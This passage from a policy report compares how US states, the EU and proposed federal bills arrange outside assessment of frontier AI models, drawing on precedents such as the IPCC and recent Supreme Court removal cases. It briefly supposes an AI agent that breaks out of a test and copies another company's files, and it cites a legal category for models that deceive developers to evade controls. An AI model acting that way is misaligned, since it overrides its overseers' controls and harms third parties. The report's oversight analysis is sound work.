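The norms held partly because many people produce the numbers by published methods, and because private payroll data would have helped expose a crude falsification. An assessment of a frontier model, by contrast, depends on a few people's judgement, and outsiders have little to compare it with. An AI assessor could copy the fixed calendar and commit to its tests before seeing the results, but neither measure would do much to protect it from a lack of money. Earlier in 2025 the bureau stopped collecting prices in three cities because it lacked resources, and this attracted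 far less attention than the firing.

### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The IPCC has scientists review the published research and write reports of thousands of pages. Representatives of its member governments (195 before the United States announced its withdrawal) then approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. Approval normally needs consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence. The scientists attend the approval sessions and can reject wording that contradicts the underlying report.

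The scientists supply the expertise, and the governments can't easily disown the result later because they have approved it. But the governments sometimes use that power to remove material. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have been awkward in climate negotiations. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that they had also deleted almost 75% of the text in the summary's section on that topic.

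The deleted material stayed in the full report, where anyone could compare it with the summary. This safeguard would be much weaker for AI. If a developer or a government negotiated the public summary of an assessment and the full text stayed confidential, readers could not find out what had been left out. An outsider cleared to read both would have to compare them and be free to say publicly that the summary was misleading.

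### When a US president can fire a watchdog

Apart from impeachment, the US Constitution doesn't mention removing officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because a president must be able to control those who carry out the laws.

The Court made a large exception nine years later in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, over political differences. The justices unanimously ruled against Roosevelt, describing the commission's duties as mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", as recounted in Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Congress later created many more commissions whose members a president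 could remove only for cause.

Members of the US audit board, the PCAOB, once had two layers of protection from removal by the president. The SEC could remove them only for cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Court struck down the board members' protection by five votes to four but left the rest of the board's design in place. The SEC used its new power to remove members without cause in 2021, when it fired the board's chairman after a change of administration.

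The Supreme Court ended the 1935 exception in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because he considered her continued service inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Court upheld the firing by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. He argued that this lets voters know whom to blame, and that an agency independent of the president is still subject to politics because Congress tends to gain the influence that the president loses.

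The three dissenters replied that the founders had never settled the question and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). They also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be exempt. In a separate case that day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her job for the time being. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes the ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. A new AI agency would have no comparable history to rely on.

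Later decisions have favoured the president. On October 19 the Court declined to hear a fired labor board member's case, though The National Law Review's *End of the Line* notes that this is not a ruling on the merits. On October 31 federal district judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Brown's challenge to his removal from the NTSB.

Brown's case is the more important one for AI. His lawyers at Democracy Forward (2025) argued that the NTSB was an expert board without substantial executive power. Friedrich accepted that Trump had violated the statute but held that the statute could not limit his power. According to RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), she counted investigating accidents, coordinating disaster responses, assisting law enforcement and issuing binding regulations as executive functions. Her ruling does not bind other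 courts, and an appeals court could disagree.

### What remains possible for a federal AI assessor

A federal body that writes binding reporting rules, licenses assessors or fines developers would almost certainly exercise executive power. The president could then remove its leaders at will, even if its founding statute said otherwise. Reserving seats for both parties would offer little protection, because a president could fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

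A body that only investigates and reports has a better argument for independence. In *Slaughter* the majority repeated an older distinction between enforcement and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. Only five justices joined that part of the opinion, and they did not decide where the boundary lies. The NTSB came fairly close to fitting this description and still lost, though it had also issued regulations.

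An assessor's need for information makes it harder to keep independent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court treats an agency as exercising executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". Forcing a developer to hand over its test logs might well qualify. An assessor that relied on voluntary access would be easier to protect from the president but would depend on developers' goodwill. Congress can issue subpoenas to inform its lawmaking, so a body that gathered documents only for Congress might avoid this dilemma, but the courts have not settled the question.

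Congress could place an AI assessor in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. The president appoints the GAO's head for 15 years with the Senate's consent, and only Congress can remove him. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that he may not execute the laws because Congress can remove him. A similar AI assessor could report to Congress but could not license or punish anyone. It would also depend on Congress for funding. In 2025, a House committee voted to cut the GAO's budget by about half, although the cut did not become law.

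The Election Assistance Commission is a useful precedent for a federal body that licenses assessors, because it oversees voting-system testing and certification and accredits the testing laboratories. In July 2026 Trump fired two of its three remaining members and the third resigned, according to The Spokesman-Review's *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members*. A White House official cited *Slaughter* as the authority for the firings, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. The commission needs three votes to act, so it could not make any decisions that the law reserves for its members.

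The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. This would stop a president's appointees from issuing a convenient finding on their own. But a president could silence an assessor by leaving seats vacant. Requiring permanent staff to publish test results by a fixed date would suit an assessor better. The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, but it also hasn't considered one designed to get around a hostile president.

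### A state agency, a nonprofit or an international panel

*Slaughter* concerns the part of the Constitution that governs the federal executive, so states can still protect their own officials from removal if their constitutions allow it. States can also divide the power to appoint those officials among several politicians. The governor appoints two of the five board members of California's privacy agency, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one each. Each can remove only their own appointees, so none of them alone can replace the majority. A similar board could oversee AI assessors, but Congress could override the state law that created it, and a state has no right to see classified federal tests.

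A nonprofit with a role set by law offers stronger protection only if it is really private. The statute that created the PCAOB calls it a private corporation, but both sides in *Free Enterprise Fund* agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The Financial Accounting Standards Board comes closer to what an AI assessor would need. Trustees of a private foundation choose its members, and listed companies must by law pay a fee to support it. The SEC can stop recognising its standards or interfere with the fee, but it cannot fire its members.

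A private nonprofit assessor has its own right to free speech, so officials could not lawfully punish it for an unwelcome report. But courts generally expect a public agency to supervise private bodies that exercise regulatory power. The nonprofit could publish findings fairly freely, but a state or federal agency would have to compel developers to provide evidence and enforce the rules. A president who took control of the federal agency could weaken the rules and cut off the nonprofit's access to evidence, but could not rewrite its findings.

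No single government can fire an international panel, but governments can withdraw money and cooperation, as the United States did when Trump ordered it to leave the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in January 2026. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which will summarise existing research much as the IPCC does. This could help settle broad disputes about what models can do, but published research seldom reveals whether one company's safeguards were switched on. IPCC assessments also take years, and a developer may release several models in that time. An international panel therefore seems better suited to agreeing on methods than to checking individual disclosures.

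### Whether an unelected assessor has a mandate

Roberts's argument about accountability applies to any independent assessor. Voters cannot elect or remove its staff, whose findings may cost a company billions or delay a useful medicine. The usual reply is that the assessor only reports and elected bodies decide what to do, just as the Office for Budget Responsibility cannot set a tax and the National Transportation Safety Board cannot ground an aircraft.

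The reply is sound but incomplete, because a report can come close to being a decision. British chancellors promise to meet fiscal targets and the OBR judges whether they are on course, so a small change in its forecast can push a chancellor to find billions of pounds. Some politicians complain, with some justification, that the forecasters are making policy, although chancellors choose the targets and can change them. An AI law that banned a release whenever an assessor called the risk "unacceptable" would give the assessor far more power, unless legislators defined unacceptable risk themselves or let an elected official overrule the finding and publish the reasons.

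Leaving decisions to elected bodies can also lead to deaths. After a 1969 crash in Connecticut, the NTSB began recommending systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Railway companies objected to the expense, and Congress did not require the systems on main lines until 2008, weeks after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. The companies finished installing them in 2020. Legislators were entitled to weigh the expense, and the board's reports meant they could not claim ignorance of the danger, but the board could not make them act sooner.

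## Laws that already combine public rules with outside assessors

By December 2026, California, Illinois, New York and the European Union had passed laws that make frontier developers disclose how they handle severe risks. The laws require similar documents but differ on who should check them. Illinois will require an outside audit every year from 2028. California is setting up a system of state-designated assessors, but developers will not have to hire them. New York relies on an office in its financial regulator, and the EU's regulator can itself examine models.

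### What developers must disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the template for the other two states' laws. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework covers thresholds, safeguards, the security of the company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its use of third parties. With each new model, the developer publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and it may report that none did.

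Other disclosures go only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

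*Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. If legislators act before they have good evidence, they may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for it may let the harm happen first. Ziosi and her co-authors value the law partly for the evidence it will generate for later laws. The law also provides a way to use that evidence, since the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, according to the California Governor's Office (2025), though evidence that nobody has checked is a poor basis for those updates.

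The Illinois act closely follows the definitions and structure of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A developer can therefore use largely the same framework in all three states. The main difference in reporting is the deadline for safety incidents, which is 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law in each state, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

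### California's voluntary assessors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about assessors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency, which answers to the governor, runs both schemes. Neither law requires developers to hire an IVO or an auditor.

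The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves most of the detail to the agency. An applicant must show its qualifications and state which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. When choosing among applicants, the agency must consider whether they can assess a model's risks, employ people with enough technical skill, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that account for false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence.

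SB 813 lets an independent verification organization (IVO) charge the developer it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the IVO may still fear that an unfavorable report will lose it next year's contract.

Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, its governance and any changes in its funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to report what it found at any developer, so legislators may learn nothing about the models from these reports.

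The main attraction for developers is a possible advantage in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant but not conclusive. A Mondaq guide to the two laws (2026) says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. SB 813 directs the agency to publish criteria for choosing assessors but does not clearly direct it to publish a standard for judging models, so a court would first have to work out which standards the agency had "identified".

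Earlier versions of the bill went much further. In the first, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models, and a developer with a certified model would have had a presumption of reasonable care in injury lawsuits, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Dropping that presumption was probably wise, given how official demand harmed credit ratings.

The June 2026 version of SB 813 included a seven-member commission, with five members appointed by the governor, that would have written two kinds of standard. The minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law. The advanced standard would have covered, among other things, whether a model's risk was appropriate given its purpose and the severity of the possible harm. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists support from AI safety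 groups and opposition from technology trade associations. By the end of August, the bill no longer included the commission or its standards. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, and it accepted the final one 37 to 0.

### California's register of auditors

From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would almost certainly qualify. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon probably would not, so much of the work of groups such as METR and Apollo Research may not require registration.

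Registration requires little of an auditor. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor supplies contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The state does not test the auditor's competence and must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The conflict rules are more demanding. An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee alone does not count as such a tie. An auditor also may not evaluate its own work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. People who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it.

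The rule is weaker in the other direction. An individual may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit but may start negotiating the day after it ends. Earlier drafts banned such jobs for 12 months. The change matters because the field is small and people move easily between the sides. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. A member of its advisory group went to OpenAI.

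AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and complaints about them go to the state's Board of Accountancy. Those standards are older and more detailed than any in AI, but similar ones did not prevent the misconduct at KPMG.

AB 1405's most useful provision may be its requirement that the auditor's report list anything within the scope of the audit that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. If a developer withheld its server logs, the auditor would have to record that. However, the auditor owes the report only to the company, which has no duty under AB 1405 to publish it or send it to the state.

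On September 18, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. It moves the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 1, 2027. The agency must finish key work on the register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The guide on Mondaq gives this deadline as May 1 in one place and December 1 in another. The order cannot change the statute's date for compulsory registration, so registration will be voluntary for auditors in 2028.

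SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, so in December 2026 California has no designated IVO and no register. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that an expert panel convened under the order has already recommended making independent verification compulsory. That would take a new law.

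### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. It is the first US state law to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Advocates had wanted audits in the two earlier state laws, but the final versions did not require them.

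According to a summary on Mondaq (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains each deviation and recommends improvements.

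The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. It must keep the report for as long as the model exists plus five years. This clearly improves on California's register, because an unfavourable finding will reach someone who can act on it.

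The act requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit also covers compliance with the framework. An auditor who finds that the company skipped a test would have to report a deviation if the company had promised the test in its framework, but would have much less to report if it hadn't. The act lets developers change a framework as long as they publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic's revised threshold for novel biological weapons would have passed such an audit, provided the company explained the change on time.

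The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to have the audit done is a violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the Mondaq summary. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.05% of that revenue. Bad publicity would probably hurt such a company more than the fine.

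Illinois did not create a register of auditors or any other form of accreditation. Each developer decides for itself whether an auditor is competent, and the Attorney General can object only afterwards. A developer could hire a Californian IVO, which would at least have passed some public vetting, but Illinois does not require it. MultiState points out that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. The EU's notified bodies needed longer than that to requalify for medical devices, even though most of them already existed.

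### New York's office and Connecticut's pilot

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its distinctive feature is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers file statements with the office identifying themselves and naming a contact, and they share the office's costs through fees. The office can write regulations and will publish annual reports.

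Putting the office in a financial regulator has some advantages. The department is used to examining companies that guard their secrets, and it knows the insurers who may one day price AI risks. It also depends less on a single year's state budget if fees cover its costs. But the office's staff will have to learn AI from scratch, and the act gives them no outside assessors to rely on. New York has built more of a permanent rule-setting body than the other two states, but the office still has to judge whether disclosures are true mainly from what developers send it.

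Connecticut chose a voluntary pilot, so the developers that join are likely to be those that expect a good result. The pilot can still show how long an assessment takes, what it costs and which records an assessor needs, and Illinois could use that information before 2028.

### The EU's Code of Practice and its regulator

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on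 the market.

The requirement for an outside evaluator comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not the AI Act itself. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, while other companies have to convince the regulator by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

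Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the risk assessment, with two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process, judged for the specific risk in question.
- The developer has looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint one.

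The exception for similar models should rarely help a company releasing its most capable model yet, because greater capabilities make it hard to argue that the models are similar. The exception for a failed search is more worrying. It keeps developers from having to wait indefinitely for an assessor, but it also means that a shortage of assessors weakens the rule. Because the developer writes the call for assessors, sets the terms and decides who is qualified, it could make an unattractive offer, find no qualified assessors and be excused from the requirement. The Code tries to limit this by requiring developers to account for the added uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

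Evaluators who get the work have better terms under the Code than under the American laws. The Code provides for adequate access, information, time and resources. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and access can include versions of the model with fewer safeguards. The developer then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report covers the external evaluations or explains why there were none. The developer publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

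Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through the AI Office. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines, including those for refusing access, can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, 3% is $60 million, sixty times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

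A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office. The Commission selects them, and they must be independent of the developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which may lead to an evaluation. This gives the panel a formal way to raise a danger that the AI Office has overlooked or would prefer to ignore.

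The Commission combines more of the six roles than any single American body does. It approves the Code, chooses the panel, can assess a model and imposes the fines, with the EU's courts as the main check. Evidence from supervision in other sectors suggests that this much power will make developers take the rules seriously. This concentration of power also exposes the finding to political pressure, since the commissioners who decide on a recall also handle trade disputes with the United States.

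### Two government institutes without legal powers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary renamed and redirected it. CAISI develops voluntary guidelines, makes testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It also studies foreign models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government's technology department, tests models before and after release and publishes research on testing methods. Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, and neither certifies that a model is safe.

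UK AISI and CAISI still influence what developers report. A company that has let UK AISI test a model usually mentions the results in its system card, and readers come to expect such tests from its competitors. CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, can also indirectly affect how state laws are applied. SB 53 makes developers explain how they incorporate national and international standards, and AB 1405 names NIST among the bodies whose standards an auditor may cite. A Californian auditor can therefore end up applying a voluntary federal guideline. A federal administration that dislikes the state laws could weaken them without going to court, by making the guidelines less demanding or not writing any.

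### How the laws divide the six roles

| | California | Illinois | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | SB 53 in force; auditor laws start in January 2027 | Starts in January 2027, audits in 2028 | Starts in January 2027 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who writes the reporting rule | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature, with regulations from the new office | EU legislators, with details in the Code |
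| Who discloses most | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models above 10^25 operations |
| Who assesses | An auditor or IVO, if the developer wants one | An auditor the developer hires | No outside assessor required | Evaluators the developer picks, and the AI Office |
| Who accredits the assessor | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
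| Who uses the finding | The developer, and perhaps a court | Emergency agency, Attorney General and public | The new office, working from developers' filings | AI Office |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

### One developer in 2028

Suppose a developer in San Francisco earned $2 billion in 2027, trains models above the American threshold, operates in all four jurisdictions and has signed the Code. It releases a new model in March 2028. In June one of its agents breaks out of a test and copies files from another company's server, injuring nobody. Suppose also that the laws stay as they are, although Congress could override the state laws.

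In California, the developer publishes its framework and, in March, a transparency report on the new model. Every quarter, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. Nobody has to check these documents, but the developer may hire a registered auditor or, if the state has designated one by then, an independent verification organization (IVO).

Under SB 53, the company may not have to report the June break-in to California. A loss of control is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a harmful cyberattack has to reach catastrophic scale, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company's own lawyers would be the first to judge whether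 the break-in qualifies. For this reason, Newsom's order asked experts to consider a broader definition.

In Illinois, the developer publishes much the same framework and transparency report, renews its disclosure statement and pays its share of the emergency agency's costs. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the agency also receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use. If the break-in counts as a critical incident, the developer must report it to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. The developer hires its first auditor during the year. If the auditor finishes in December, the public may not see the redacted report until January 2029, ten months after the release, when the developer may already have replaced the model.

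Developers file an identifying statement and other documents with New York's office, and have 72 hours to report incidents. The office can ask questions and publish what it learns in its annual report, but no outside assessor examines the model on its behalf.

The AI Office receives the most information. The developer sends it the framework and, by the time the model goes on sale in Europe, a detailed report with the results of the external evaluation. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The developer would probably have to report the June break-in within five days, the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office could then ask for the logs and test the model itself.

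CAISI and UK AISI may have tested the model before March if the developer invited them. If they found the weakness that the agent later used, they could warn the company, but they could not delay the release.

The developer reports to five public bodies: one in California, two in Illinois, one in New York and one in Brussels. It chose both sets of outsiders who check its work. Suppose it had left its biological classifiers switched off for contractors, as Anthropic did. The Illinois auditor would have the best chance of finding out, because that audit covers internal controls, but only if the auditor thought to ask about the contractor platform. The European evaluators would probably miss it, because they test what the model can do.

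### Who picks the assessor and the standard

Under all of these laws, the developer picks the outside assessor, except when the AI Office appoints its own experts. None of the laws assigns assessors by lottery or pays them from a common fund, although Illinois and New York already collect fees from developers to pay for administering their laws. Extending those fees to pay for audits would be a small legal step. Letting the state choose the auditor would be a larger one, and it is the part of the Gujarat package that developers have most reason to resist.

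Neither of California's two laws has a rule against assessor shopping like the EU's rule for medical devices, so a developer could use the mildest of several reports in court and withhold the others. AB 1405 makes auditors keep their reports for ten years, so someone suing the developer after an accident might obtain the withheld reports if they know to ask and the developer cannot claim legal privilege. This requirement would not help before an accident.

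The standards are even less settled than the choice of assessor. Generally accepted auditing standards, which Illinois uses, govern how an auditor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion, but not how well a safeguard should work. California asks auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that none exist. Even the Code, the most detailed of these texts, has developers define the level of risk they will accept, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

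An assessor in any of these jurisdictions will spend much of its time comparing a developer's conduct with the developer's own promises. This is worth doing because companies do break their promises, sometimes without noticing, but it rewards vague promises. A developer that commits to "appropriate testing" has less to fear from an audit than one that commits to 20 named tests, though regulators should want to encourage the second. California's abandoned advanced standard would have reduced this problem by making at least some of the criteria public.

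### Access and the consequences of a bad finding

The Code gives outside assessors their strongest claim to access, but developers can decline to sign it. The AI Office itself has a legal right to access, backed by a fine. California gives assessors no right of access, so they see only what their contracts allow. An Illinois auditor needs to see internal records because the audit covers internal controls, but records of a test cannot replace rerunning the test on a model without its safeguards.

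The consequences of an unfavorable finding vary by jurisdiction. The EU's AI Office can order a recall. In Illinois, the Attorney General can use the auditor's report as evidence against the company that paid for it, so that company has a strong interest in how the auditor interprets "substantially" complying. An auditor might describe a serious lapse as a minor deviation within substantial compliance, and readers of a redacted report would find it hard to object. In California, an unfavorable audit has no automatic consequence for the developer, but an auditor that does poor work can lose its registration after written notice and a chance to fix the problem.

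None of the state laws discussed here makes a release depend on an assessor's approval, so members of an inexperienced profession don't have to approve or block products worth billions. But a developer can receive a damning report, publish a redacted version on time, pay at most a few million dollars if a court finds a violation, and keep the model on sale. If the danger is immediate, an attorney general would have to seek an emergency court order based on an audit designed to review the previous year.

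## Rival proposals and what experts and the public want

While the states were passing their laws in 2026, members of Congress, the White House, Anthropic, OpenAI and California's government each proposed another design for outside assessment. The designs differ mainly in who picks the assessor, who decides what counts as safe enough, and whether a bad finding can stop a release.

### The FRONTIER Act

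The most detailed design is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23. It contains most of the safety provisions from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. They split up the draft because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

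The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies that have trained models with more than 10^26 operations into three tiers, based on their finances over the previous 36 months:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, also publishes a safety framework and hires an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
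- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. The IVO has a harder job, because it judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only the developer's own staff use. It reports at least every six months and must file a supplementary report within seven days if new information overturns an earlier finding.

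A new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs and could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings. An IVO would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad one. The developer would have 30 days to publish a redacted copy, and the under secretary could review redactions that officials consider too broad. A developer that refused access or failed to hire an IVO would risk a fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, far above the maximum for a violation in Illinois.

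IVOs would apply an unusual standard, under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It would pass if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fail if the chance were 6%, an expected loss of $60 billion. No current test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so the IVO would have to rely on judgement. It would also be deciding how much danger the public should bear for benefits that may go to other people, with a mandate from Congress but very little guidance.

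The developer chooses and pays its IVO. The bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless victims prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This should make IVOs less defensive than auditors who fear being sued, but it leaves them with little to lose except their licence and reputation. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it verified fell short, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule rewards IVOs for reporting faults, but it also gives them reason to recommend a remedy for every conceivable weakness, because any of those recommendations might later save their licence.

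### When the government could stop a model

If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, then for renewable periods of 90 days after a written finding. The developer can demand a hearing and later go to court. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks up to ten years in prison.

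The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A government in a dispute with a developer would therefore have to state its evidence and defend it before a judge. But the under secretary and the secretary both serve in the president's administration, so a president who wanted a model released could block an order even if the IVO's report was alarming.

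The bill also leaves a gap when safeguards are inadequate but a catastrophe is not imminent. If an IVO reported that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, the developer would have to explain its response within 14 days, but the bill does not clearly require the developer to fix the fault or delay the release. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO approach, welcomed the bill but asked for government powers to make developers fix inadequate safeguards earlier.

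### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Both companies published proposals in early June, around the time of the discussion draft. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the proposals with that draft. Fathom wants government-licensed assessors, so it prefers the designs that include them, but the differences it describes are substantial.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would have CAISI, the federal testing centre, set the safety outcomes that models must achieve. Qualified outside evaluators would check whether models achieve them, under a system with licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient assessor. The government could block or deter the release of a model if an assessment showed an unacceptable risk. This goes further than the FRONTIER Act because the danger would not have to be imminent.

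Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would hire their own auditors, who would not need a government licence. CAISI would set the audit method but not the level of safety a model must reach, and the government's role would be advisory. An auditor could establish that a developer had tested its model properly, but the developer would decide whether the results were good enough. The blueprint does ask developers to let the government see some things outsiders rarely see, including powerful models in internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

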